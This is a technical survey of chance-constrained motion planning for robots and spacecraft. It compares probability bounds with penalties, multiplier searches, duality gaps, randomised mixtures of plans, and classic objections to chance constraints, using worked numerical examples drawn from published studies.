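The three policies that Ono and colleagues tested on their grid with five obstacles came from bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and they show how much of a bound goes unused. Some of it is lost because the algorithm did not find a policy whose step risks add up to exactly the bound. The rest is lost because Boole's inequality overstates the risk. The table gives both losses in percentage points:

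| Risk bound | Lost by the algorithm | Lost to Boole's inequality | Risk actually taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.30 | 0.65 | 8.05% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06% |

With the two tighter bounds, Boole's inequality accounts for most of the unused risk, but this is at most 0.14 points.

Using slightly less risk than the bound permits seems to have little effect on the route. Ono and colleagues also planned paths on 100 grids with random obstacles. The paths averaged 82.6 cells with a 1% bound, 86.7 with 0.1% and 87.2 with 0.01%. Tightening the bound from 1% to 0.01% made the average path less than 6% longer, so a planner that aims for 1% and achieves 0.81% probably adds very little distance. The route can change more abruptly on a single map. In one example, the planned path went through a narrow gap with a 10% bound, through a wider gap with 1% or 0.1%, and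 along a longer route with 0.01%.

Wang and Gros derive a method that doesn't need Boole's inequality. Their planner works backwards through the mission as usual, but its state includes an entire function as well as the robot's position. This makes the problem much harder to solve, and their worked example has only one dimension.

### Planners from 2026

Many current planners still limit the risk at each step. *U-OBCA* (2026), which plans trajectories for vehicles, sets a maximum collision probability for each obstacle at each time instant. With four obstacles and 50 instants, there are 200 limits. To guarantee a mission risk of at most 1% using Boole's inequality and equal limits, a designer would have to set each one to 0.005%.

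*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) combines a limit on collision probability at each step with a penalty for predicted risk. A robot driving among pedestrians replans continually. Each time, it generates many slightly different sequences of commands and predicts the collision probability at every step, counting all pedestrians together. It discards any sequence that exceeds the limit at any step and adds a penalty to each remaining sequence in proportion to its predicted risk. It then averages the remaining sequences, giving more weight to those with lower cost, and carries out the first command of the result.

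The penalty gives the robot a reason to keep reducing risk when it is already below the limit, which a bound alone does not. In crowded simulated corridors, the robot's success rate was nearly 28% better than comparable planners'. But the limit applies to individual sequences, and the average of acceptable sequences can still be dangerous. If half pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, their average may go straight toward the pedestrian.

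Researchers have also tried to avoid assuming a bell curve. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) keeps a robot arm in positions where the collision probability is at most Δ, using Cantelli's inequality, which is valid for any distribution. This makes the planner much more cautious. To ensure at most a 1% chance of crossing a threshold, the average must be 9.95 standard deviations from it under Cantelli's inequality, compared with 2.33 for a bell curve.

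In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) set a safety margin from the robot's measured errors, without needing to know how those errors arise. They use an approximate model to plan for a set of practice problems, run the plans on the real robot and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each run. If the permitted failure rate is 10%, they choose a margin that covers about 90% of these distances, enlarge the obstacles by that amount and shrink the goal region to match. Because each distance is the largest in its run, the margin covers the entire trajectory, and the planner does not have to divide the permitted failure rate between steps.

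The method needs at least 99 practice problems to give a finite margin for a 1% bound, and at least 99,999 for a 0.001% bound. The guarantee is an average over problems, so a robot that always fails on a tenth of them and never fails on the rest still meets a 10% bound.

### Reasons for preferring a bound

Some operators state their safety requirements as probabilities. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by comparing its probability of landing safely with a threshold. According to Ono and colleagues, the threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. A planner with a chance constraint can use such a threshold directly, whereas the designer of a penalty-based planner has to search for a penalty that achieves it. Wang and Gros cite this difficulty as a reason to use chance constraints.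 The evidence that operators state requirements this way comes mainly from spaceflight, though, and even there the limit on collective launch risk is an average rather than a probability.

A bound also keeps its meaning when the map changes. With the penalty of 100, the risk in the 2013 experiment ranged from 0.9% to 12.15% depending on where the obstacle was. With a 1% bound and optimised shares, the mean risk was 0.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points. The two vehicles differed, but the definitions predict this contrast, because a bound fixes the risk and lets the cost vary, while a penalty lets both vary. This advantage is weaker for a planner like the one by Natraj and colleagues, whose bound holds only on average over many problems. A bound also has no unit, so a designer can move it from a planner that counts metres to one that counts grid cells without recalculating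 it.

The length of the mission still matters, because a 1% bound on a ten-minute delivery is much less strict per hour than the same bound on a ten-hour inspection. Designers can therefore reuse a bound only for comparable missions, just as they can reuse a penalty only if the units stay the same.

Finally, other people can check whether a policy meets a bound by simulating it many times and comparing its failure rate with Δ. They can measure the risk of a penalty-based policy in the same way, but the penalty doesn't set a limit on that risk. US launch rules similarly require operators' risk analyses to be statistically valid and at least as conservative as the evidence from earlier mishaps and tests.

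A tighter bound requires more test runs. If a policy completes 300 independent runs without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that its probability of failure is below 1% per run. Lowering the bound to 0.001% takes about 300,000 such runs. A physical robot usually can't complete that many. A simulator can, but the resulting bound is valid only if the simulator's model of the disturbances is right.

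## When a bound can be replaced by a penalty

A planner that works backwards makes each decision separately, but under a bound on risk over the whole mission, whether the robot can take a risk in one state depends on how much risk its policy takes in all the others. The usual solution is to turn the bound back into a penalty and have an algorithm find the penalty value at which the bound holds.

### From a bound to a multiplier

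The planner minimises

E[C] + λ × (E[N] − Δ),

where E[N] is the expected number of time steps in failure and λ, the multiplier, is zero or more. The expression is called the Lagrangian, after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. E[N] stands in for the probability of failure, which it never understates, because it adds up step by step as costs do. The term λΔ is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is E[C] + λ·E[N], the objective of an ordinary planner with a penalty of λ for each step in failure.

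Raising λ never makes the best policy riskier. It adds more to the total of any riskier policy than to the total of the current best one, so a riskier policy can't overtake it. An algorithm can therefore find the right λ by trial. In their paper on space exploration, Ono and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Solve the problem with λ = 0. If the lowest-cost policy already meets the bound, return it.
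2. Check feasibility. Ignore the costs and find the policy with the lowest E[N]. If even that is above Δ, report that the problem has no solution.
3. Find a λ large enough for the best policy to meet the bound. The right value lies between 0 and this λ.
4. Try a value in between. Solve the MDP with it, then compute the policy's E[N] in a second backward pass. If E[N] is above Δ, the trial value becomes the lower end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the upper end.
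5. Repeat step 4 until the possible error is small enough, then return the policy for the upper end, which meets the bound.

A planner with a fixed penalty has no equivalent of step 2. If every policy is dangerous, it returns the one with the lowest expected cost and gives no warning. The check in step 2 can reject a solvable problem, though, because E[N] can overstate the risk.

Take the robot that can swing wide of a gap or approach it. Suppose the designer sets a bound of 5%, and the algorithm halves the interval at each trial:

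| λ tried | Best policy | Risk | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approach and drive through regardless | 12% | No |
| 100 | Swing wide | 0% | Yes |
| 50 | Approach, back out if off-centre | 4% | Yes |
| 25 | Approach, back out if off-centre | 4% | Yes |
| 12.5 | Approach, back out if off-centre | 4% | Yes |
| 6.25 | Approach and drive through regardless | 12% | No |

The search converges to λ = 10, where driving through and backing out have equal expected cost for the off-centre robot, and returns the policy with a 4% risk. Any fixed penalty between 10 and 55 would have produced the same policy, so a penalty can replace the bound here. With the bound, however, the designer only had to choose the 5% limit and didn't need to find a penalty in that range.

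Halving the interval takes about ten trials to reach a tolerance of 0.001, whereas subgradient methods, the general-purpose alternative, can take on the order of a million. Ono and colleagues used Brent's method, which is at least as fast as halving, and typically needed 10 to 30 trials.

Geibel and Wysotzki had earlier used reinforcement learning to approach the same value from the other direction, starting with a high penalty and lowering it. They multiply the reward by a weight ξ and subtract the risk, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ if the program discounts both in the same way. The program starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, to find out first whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. In a test on a six-by-six grid with a limit of 13%, it stopped at ξ = 0.64, equivalent to a penalty of about 1.6 when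 reaching the goal earns 1. The final policy did not exceed the limit from any square, whereas the policy that ignored risk had exceeded it from two.

### Landing on Mars

Ono and colleagues applied their algorithm to a simulated landing at East Margaritifer, a real site on Mars. The map, made from orbital images, covers an area two kilometres square in one-metre cells. Steep slopes and rocks count as failure states. After landing, a rover has to visit a given number of nine science targets, labelled A to I, and the cost is the length of the shortest drive that does so.

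The lander can correct its projected landing point three times on the way down, and a random error follows each correction:

| Stage | Largest correction | Error (three standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into the atmosphere | 3,000 m | 500 m |
| Powered descent | 20 m | 10 m |
| Avoidance of hazards seen from close up | 6 m | 2 m |

Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram developed the model of these stages in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis* to compare the benefits of a more precise landing with those of a rover that drives better. They planned for the worst possible error in the last two stages because no probability distributions existed for such new technology. Ono and colleagues assumed bell curves instead, so the small probabilities below are only as reliable as that assumption.

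| Risk bound | Multiplier λ | Risk taken | Expected drive, as published | Nearest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m | D |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.0160% | 644.82 m | E |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | E |

The cost is in metres, so the multiplier is too. With the 1% bound, the planner treats losing the lander as equivalent to about 725 metres of driving. Nobody chose this figure directly. It follows from the 1% bound, the terrain and the landing errors, so the same bound at another site would imply a different figure.

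The penalty of 725 metres is the rate at which the planner can exchange risk for distance once it has used up the bound. It isn't an estimate of what the Mars lander is worth, though it looks absurdly low if read as one. The rate is low because a little extra driving removes much of the risk at this site. Moving the target from D to E adds only seven or eight metres to the expected drive and cuts the risk by a factor of about 60. A mission manager who saw those numbers would probably tighten the bound.

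The effective penalty for losing the lander may be even lower. The published cost map shows hazardous ground as flat areas with a cost of λ, which suggests that a failed landing includes no driving distance. If so, the cost of losing the lander is only about 85 metres higher than that of landing safely and driving 640 metres. This would also explain why the three multipliers are so close together when the bounds differ by a factor of 100. If λ were below about 640, aiming for the rocks would have a lower total cost than landing safely, so every tight bound needs a multiplier above that level.

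With the 0.1% bound, the planner used less than a sixth of the risk it was allowed. As the penalty λ passes about 800, the best target jumps from near D to near E, where there are fewer obstacles. The risk jumps from above 0.1% to below it, so no penalty produces a risk of exactly 0.1%. A small error in a hand-set penalty near 800 could send the lander to the wrong target.

However, using the remaining risk would have lowered the cost very little. The returned policy minimises cost plus λ times risk, so no policy within the bound can improve on its cost by more than λ times the unused risk, which is 801 × 0.084%, or 67 centimetres.

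The published distances do not quite fit the multipliers. Tightening the bound from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the risk by 0.0066 percentage points, which at 801 to 910.5 metres per lander should add five or six centimetres to the drive, but the published figures differ by 72 centimetres. They would fit if they were values of the Lagrangian, which is the expected drive minus λ times the unused risk. The expected drives would then be 7, 67 and 0.5 centimetres longer than the published figures, and the choice of target would not change.

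### Routes that no penalty selects

A jump does more harm when a good plan lies inside it. Suppose a robot has three routes:

| Route | Ordinary cost | Risk | Total with a penalty of 100 | With 160 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 2% | 10 | 11.2 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 5% | 7 | 10 | 12 |

Under a 3% bound, B is the best single route, because C is too risky and A has a higher cost. But no penalty makes the planner choose B, because B has a lower total than A only if the penalty is below 100, and a lower total than C only if it is above 200. The planner chooses C if the penalty is below 160 and A if it is above 160.

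A graph with risk along the bottom and cost up the side shows why. Plans with the same total lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and the penalty sets how steep it is. Minimising the total means sliding the line down as far as it can go while still touching a plan. Whatever the slope, that plan is at the outer edge. The straight line from A to C has a cost of 6.8 at 2% risk, and B lies above it at 8, so the sliding line always reaches A or C last. If B cost 6, it would lie below the line from A to C, and any penalty between about 133 and 200 would select it.

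The multiplier algorithm also misses B. With a 3% bound, it narrows its interval to 160 and returns A, which meets the bound but has a cost 2 higher than B's.

Geibel and Wysotzki called their weighted method heuristic and noted that the optimal policy under a risk limit generally has to randomise. Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, studied a team of human and robot first responders in a city. They found that large penalties failed to give good solutions even in a relatively simple planning problem. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, credit Undurti and How with showing that for some problems no penalty gives the optimal policy, and add a minimal example. The planner chooses once between three actions, under a risk limit that rises with the reward. It selects the third action for penalties below 125 and the first for penalties above 125, with a tie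 at 125. It never selects the second action, which has the highest reward of the actions that meet the limit.

The shape of the trade-off determines whether some penalty selects the best policy under a bound, as in the example of the gap. A designer can't tell this from the bound alone.

### Flipping a coin between two plans

The robot can do better than B by choosing randomly between A and C. If it takes C 60% of the time, its probability of collision is 0.6 × 5% = 3%, and its expected cost is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2.

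This number can also be calculated from the multiplier. At λ = 160, A and C both have a total of 10, and subtracting λΔ, or 4.8, leaves 5.2. No plan within the bound, random or not, has an expected cost below 5.2, and no other multiplier gives a higher lower limit on expected cost. The best single route within the bound costs 8, and the difference of 2.8 is the duality gap.

Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove that this holds in general. Choosing at random between plans at the start of a mission lowers the optimal expected cost by exactly the duality gap of the problem without randomising. A mixture of K + 1 plans is enough for K constraints, so one constraint needs at most two. All the plans in the mixture are optimal at the same multiplier, so the search for λ already finds them, as the best policies at the two ends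 of its interval, and the planner only has to calculate the probability of choosing each.

Randomising between A and C lets the planner reach any point on the straight line between them on the graph. Without a constraint, this gains the planner nothing, because the expected cost of a mixture lies between those of A and C, and choosing the option with the lower expected cost does at least as well. With a bound, randomising can help because the robot can offset the risk of C against the safety of A.

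Ono and colleagues tested the idea on a 100-by-100 grid with a 2% bound:

| Plan | Expected path length | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safer policy | 130.8 | 0.64% |
| Riskier policy | 98.7 | 2.28% |
| Safer 17% of the time, riskier 83% | 104.2 | 2.0% |

The riskier policy only just exceeds the bound, so mixing in a little of the safer one is enough, and the mixture's path is a fifth shorter than the safer policy's. This added 0.14 seconds to a computing time of about 20 seconds. The comparison may overstate the mixture's advantage, because the safer policy came from the same kind of multiplier search that misses B, and that search could also have missed a better single policy between the two. The true duality gap is therefore at most 26.6 cells and may be much smaller.

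Large gaps also seem to be uncommon. When Ono and colleagues placed four obstacles at random on each of 200 maps, the mixture had the same cost as the best single plan on 163 of them. On the other 37 its cost was lower, often only slightly.

### Why engineers avoid the coin

The coin flip is hard to defend to an accident inquiry because the risk is within the stated 3% limit only before the flip. If the coin selects C, the robot takes a route that the operator knows has a 5% risk.

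An operator with a large fleet can answer that, over 1,000 deliveries, sending 600 robots along C and 400 along A leads to about 30 collisions, the number that a 3% bound allows. A fixed rota could assign the routes without a coin. This answer is weaker for a single expensive spacecraft, although its chance of loss before the flip is 3% whether the uncertainty comes from the coin or from the terrain.

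There are also practical objections to randomised policies. Ayton and Williams cite earlier arguments that such policies are hard to execute reliably, particularly when several robots work together, and add that deterministic policies are easier to interpret and repeat. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, partly to keep the robot's behaviour predictable.

This preference makes the computation harder. As Ayton and Williams note, a planner can find the best randomised policy for a constrained MDP in polynomial time. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A designer who rules out randomising therefore usually has to accept an approximate solution.

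Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result showing that, with one constraint, a fixed starting state and the same discount factor for reward and risk, an optimal policy has to choose at random in at most one state, and only between two actions there. In a noisy environment, the robot can sometimes avoid that random choice. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same position, but if the first gust of wind is equally likely to push a drone left or right, the policy can take the risky route from one side and the safe route from the other. This splits its runs between the routes much as a coin flip would.

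Another option is to change the constraint. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023), on robots that can't observe their state exactly, adds a limit for every possible history of the run so far. The paper proves that at least one deterministic policy is then optimal. In the three-route example, applying the 3% limit again after the robot has chosen its route would rule out C and make B the best choice, but the robot would lose the 2.8 that the coin would have saved.

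### When the duality gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap disappears under four conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- At least one policy meets every constraint with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition.
- Each constraint limits the expected discounted sum of some quantity.
- The robot may use any policy, including randomised ones.

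The proof uses the amount of time a policy spends on each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected reward and expected failures are both weighted sums of these amounts. A randomised policy can produce any blend of two policies' amounts, so the set of achievable results has no dents where a plan like B could be the best available. With finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem becomes a linear program, for which a zero gap is a standard result. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives this version of the proof.

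The theorem covers the probability of failure if the designer counts each failure once and does not discount it away.

The condition that the robot may use any policy is the hardest to meet in practice. A learned policy is usually a neural network, which can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the remaining gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the error by 100. They also concede that most networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a policy can't pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, because its mean points at one side or straight at the middle. It therefore can't represent the mixture on which the theorem depends.

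Their experiment shows how much the choice of policy matters. A simulated agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap vanished when the program solved the penalised problem exactly at each step, and shrank more slowly when it made only a rough improvement. When the policy had to treat all the squares in a block alike, the gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful route.

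### Zero gap does not mean a penalty will do

A zero gap means that the best multiplier gives the right value, but solving the penalised problem with that multiplier may still give the wrong policy. At λ = 160, routes A and C have the same total, and so does every mixture of them, so the penalty doesn't single out the 60:40 mixture. A planner that minimises the total can return A, which leaves permitted risk unused, or C, which violates the bound.

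Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a starker example. A robot moves between a base and two regions that it must monitor. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The best policy chooses with equal probability between the two moves available in each place, and spends a third of its time in each place. If the two requirements are replaced with weights on time spent in the regions, and time at the base has a weight of 1, no choice of weights singles out this policy. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base whenever it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same.

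Their solution is to keep adjusting the multipliers while the robot operates. When the robot falls short of the required share for a region, that region's weight rises until the robot switches to it. No single policy in the sequence meets all the requirements, but switching between them does over time. In a test with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps.

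This works well for monitoring, because the robot can make up time missed in one region later. With collisions, a robot can meet its long-run average limit by becoming careful after too many crashes, but it can't undo those crashes, and if a collision destroys it, it has no later steps in which to compensate. The operator of a single mission therefore needs the mixture's probabilities worked out in advance.

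The gap can also return when the constraint has a different form. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the peak cost, which is the highest cost at any step, instead of the sum. Its counterexample has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action gives a reward of 4, has a cost of 0 and ends the run. The second gives a reward of 8, has a cost of 0.5 and lets the run continue. The expected peak cost must be at most 0.4. If the robot has to use the same probabilities at every step, it must take the first action at least 20% of the time. Direct calculation then gives a maximum expected return of 25.7, while the multiplier gives an upper bound of only 64.8.

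The gap in this example arises because the robot has no memory. A robot that chooses once, taking the first action with probability 0.2 and otherwise repeating the second forever, has the same expected peak cost of 0.4 and earns the full 64.8. Once a robot has incurred the peak cost, further steps at that cost do not raise the peak, but a policy without memory keeps giving up the reward anyway. The same problem arises with a bound on the probability of at least one collision if runs continue after a collision and the state does not record whether the robot has already collided.

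Some problems with continuous movement have no gap. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) proves this for chance-constrained control under certain assumptions about the dynamics and the cost. Under those assumptions, a planner with the right penalty solves the bounded problem exactly. The paper contrasts this with the method of Ono and colleagues, which generally leaves a gap and may produce a suboptimal policy.

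A designer who is unsure of the probabilities may specify a range for each one and require the policy to meet its limit in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of such a problem in which the gap is above zero even though the policy may randomise. The gap in that example is zero when the range shrinks to a single value. The zero-gap theorem therefore applies when the designer knows how often the robot's wheels slip, but may fail when the designer has only a range.

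## Objections to probability bounds

A risk bound may be the wrong requirement even when an algorithm can enforce it exactly. A chance constraint counts a scuffed bumper and a destroyed robot each as one failure, so a 1% bound allows a route with a 1% chance of scuffing the bumper and also one with a 1% chance of destroying the robot.

### Failures of different severity

A designer can set a separate bound for each kind of failure, as Ono and colleagues did for their simulated air taxi. Rossi, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees*, give examples from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. One planner must keep the chance of low battery voltage below 0.01%, and another must keep the chance of hardware failure below 0.001%.

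Separate bounds on scuffs and crashes can still produce odd priorities. Suppose a robot is allowed to scuff something in 10% of its missions and to crash in 0.01%. Its current plan reaches the scuffing limit but has a crash risk of only 0.002%. The planner will raise the crash risk fivefold to save a second, because the crash bound has no effect until the plan reaches it. On the same map, it may take a long detour to avoid any additional risk of scuffing.

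Another option is to limit the average loss over the worst outcomes, the measure that Meggendorfer uses. Suppose two routes each have a 1% chance of a collision, which costs $100 on one route and $10,000 on the other. The average loss over the worst 1% of runs is then $100 on the first route and $10,000 on the second, so a limit of $1,000 allows only the first. But the designer has to assign a value to every kind of damage, which is also the hard part of setting a penalty. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) mentions a version that avoids this by using the robot's distance from safe space, which lets a designer control how deep the robot can go into an obstacle.

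*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses the worst-case average for robots that are unsure of their own position. If a robot estimates a 10% chance that its next step costs 100 and a 90% chance that it costs 1, the expected cost is 10.9, but the average over the worst tenth is 100. The planner uses 100 as the cost of the step. This makes it more cautious about severe outcomes, but it still weighs costs against each other and sets no limit on the probability of failure.

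### A penny more for a product that never fails

Once a planner that minimises cost meets its probability bound, reducing the risk further does not improve its objective. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, illustrate this with two product designs. One only just meets the required reliability, while the other costs a penny more and never fails. A chance-constrained program always rejects the second, and the engineer may never learn that it existed. Bordley and Pollock warn that someone injured by the first design could sue the company, since a negligibly more expensive design would have prevented the injury.

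A small penalty for risk below the bound, like the one in the planner by Serfling and colleagues, fixes this case. If the first design fails 1% of the time and the penalty is $10 per failure, the program will choose the design that never fails even when it costs up to 10 cents more.

Bordley and Pollock prefer to drop the bound. They maximise the probability that a design meets both its safety requirements and an uncertain performance target. Suppose the target is a maximum cost, equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000. A $500 design that works 99% of the time scores 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495. A design that always works scores at least as much if it costs $505 or less. The engineer would therefore pay up to $5 to remove a 1% risk of failure, which implies a penalty of $500 per failure. The engineer sets this penalty indirectly, by describing the target.

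### A limit that rises with the reward

Under a 1% bound, a planner rejects a route with a 1.01% risk of collision even if it would save an hour, yet it accepts a 0.99% risk to save a second. The operator may want this behavior if the 1% is a legal limit, but the rejection is hard to justify if somebody picked 1% because it is a round number.

Ayton and Williams describe the problem with the example of an underwater vehicle that collects samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. With a low bound, the vehicle stays far from obstacles even when the most interesting samples are beside them. With a high bound, it goes close to obstacles for samples that are barely better. Ayton and Williams therefore let the permitted risk rise with the policy's expected reward, along a curve that never gets steeper. In one test they used

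Δ(x) = (1 − e^(−0.4x)) × (0.015 + 0.001x),

where x is the expected reward. This permits a risk of about 0.5% for a reward of 1, 1.7% for a reward of 5 and 2.5% for a reward of 10.

A limit on the probability of failure that depends on reward is hard to enforce because a high reward in one part of a policy can allow more risk in an unrelated part. The program Vulcan avoids this by checking each possible failure-free run separately. If the actions in a run have a combined probability of failure p, then p/(1 − p) must not exceed the limit for the reward those actions earn on average. The average of p/(1 − p), counting failed runs as zero, equals the policy's probability of failure. Because the curve of the limit against reward never gets steeper, a policy whose runs all pass the check also meets the limit as a whole.

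In the test, a simulated vehicle made nine moves through a field with a narrow gap between two obstacles. It went through the gap after good samples, or when it expected good ones nearby, and turned away after poor ones. The separate checks lose some reward because they rule out some policies that would have met the limit. In small gambling problems where Ayton and Williams could compute the best policy, Vulcan's method lost an average of 4.45% of the reward in the cases where it lost any.

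A rising limit makes the trade-off more reasonable, but a planner will still reject a policy just above the curve and won't favor one for being well below it. The designer also has to choose a whole curve instead of a number. With the simplest curve, a straight line such as Δ(x) = 0.004x, the policy has to earn at least 250 units of reward for each expected failure, so the designer has in effect set a fixed penalty for failure again.

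### Driving into a visible blockage

A bound on the whole mission can also permit a collision that the robot foresees. Suppose a shortcut costs 2 and a detour costs 10. Debris blocks the shortcut on 1% of days, and taking it on those days makes a collision certain. If the bound is 1% and a collision adds nothing to the ordinary cost, the lowest-cost plan within the bound is to take the shortcut every day, even when the robot sees the debris.

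A robot that can't see the debris takes the shortcut every day, at a cost of 2 and a risk of exactly 1%. If the robot is then given a camera that always shows whether the shortcut is clear, taking the shortcut every day still has the lowest cost, and its risk at the start of the mission is still 1%. The planner therefore keeps the same policy, and on the one day in a hundred when debris blocks the shortcut, the robot drives into it even though the camera shows it.

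The designer can prevent this by requiring the bound to hold given what the robot has seen. On a blocked day, the shortcut has a collision probability of 100%, so the robot must take the detour. The expected cost becomes 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10, or 2.08. The robot no longer collides, but its expected cost is higher than it would be without the camera. Because the planner's objective includes only cost, the camera makes the result worse by that measure.

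A less reliable camera does less harm. Suppose it detects the debris on half of the blocked days and never raises a false alarm. When it detects no debris, the chance that the shortcut is blocked is about 0.5%, which is within the bound.

| What the robot sees | When the 1% bound applies | Expected cost | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At the start | 2.00 | 1% |
| Every blockage | At the start | 2.00 | 1% |
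| Half of the blockages | After looking | 2.04 | 0.5% |
| Every blockage | After looking | 2.08 | 0% |

The camera does harm only because the bound allowed the robot to risk the shortcut without it. With a 0.5% bound, a robot without a camera could not take the shortcut every day. If it had to choose a single route, it would take the detour at a cost of 10, and a perfect camera would reduce its cost by 7.92.

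A planner with a penalty doesn't have this problem. With a penalty of 100, taking the shortcut blind has an expected cost of 3, and the perfect camera reduces it to 2.08. More information can never raise the lowest expected cost, because the robot can always ignore the information.

### The dispute over Blau's example

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which perfect and partial information both had negative value, and perfect information had the lower value. The same is true in the camera example, where perfect information has a value of −0.08 and partial information −0.04. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* criticized Blau for only sketching the wider philosophical objections to chance constraints that were supposed to follow.

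Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance constraints with models that include the cost of corrective action after something goes wrong. The two kinds of model can be mathematically equivalent without meaning the same thing economically, and they concluded that much of the practical usefulness is lost in moving to a chance constraint. They also found little evidence that people applied chance-constrained programming with the necessary care, and called it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

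Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had helped invent the method in the 1950s, defended it in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983). They wrote that the critics had condemned the whole method based on one simple, artificial example and had analysed even that incorrectly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this issue was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

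Another defence was to rewrite the problem with a utility function, a single score that covers both costs and failures, so that information never has negative value. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming"* objects that the rewritten problem isn't equivalent to the original, so the non-negative value of information in it does not refute Blau. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, likewise used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model.

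The arithmetic of the camera example leaves little doubt that the effect exists, but whether it matters depends on what the planner controls. If the camera is always on, a designer who wants fewer crashes gets one fewer per hundred missions, and the average cost rises by 0.08 per mission. If the planner also decides where to point the camera, it will leave the camera pointing away from the shortcut, because that keeps the expected cost at 2.

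### Keeping the limit in force during the run

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* analyses the same behaviour under a limit on an expected cost, such as average wheel damage, instead of on a probability.

In the paper's main example, a rover can drive through tunnel A, which has a 50% chance of being rocky, or tunnel B, which is clear. Rocks cause 10 units of damage, and the limit on expected damage is 5. The rover first looks at A with a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks, the expected damage in A is 8. If it indicates no rocks, the expected damage is 2. The average is 5, so a policy of always driving through A meets the limit. This policy also earns the most, 12 compared with 10 for B, so the rover enters A even after the sensor has indicated rocks. The paper calls this "stochastic self-destruction", because the rover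 breaks the limit in half of its runs although it could have avoided doing so by taking B.

Replanning after each observation prevents the violation in this example, but it reduced the rover's average reward in the test from 12.00 to 6.12. The rover heads for A, sees the warning and turns back to B, which earns less than going straight to B.

Under the paper's recursive limits, the expected damage so far plus the expected damage still to come must stay within the original limit after every possible sequence of events. The planner can then work backwards again, provided it treats the remaining allowance as part of the state. The paper compares the resulting algorithm with a standard constrained planner called CGCP. Each cell gives the share of runs that broke the recursive limit and then the average reward:

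| Problem | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | Recursive limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel example, simplified | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Choosing a door without a tiger | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| Collecting rocks, small map | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Collecting rocks, medium map | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Collecting rocks, large map | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
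| Tunnels, larger version | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

The violation rates make CGCP look worse than it is, because it only had to meet the limit at the start. But they show that the behaviour is common and not confined to one contrived example. The recursive limits reduce reward by between 2% and 39% compared with CGCP, excluding the tiger problem, where rewards are negative. Some of the loss on the large map may be due to an unfinished search, since each algorithm had only 300 seconds and the new one scales less well.

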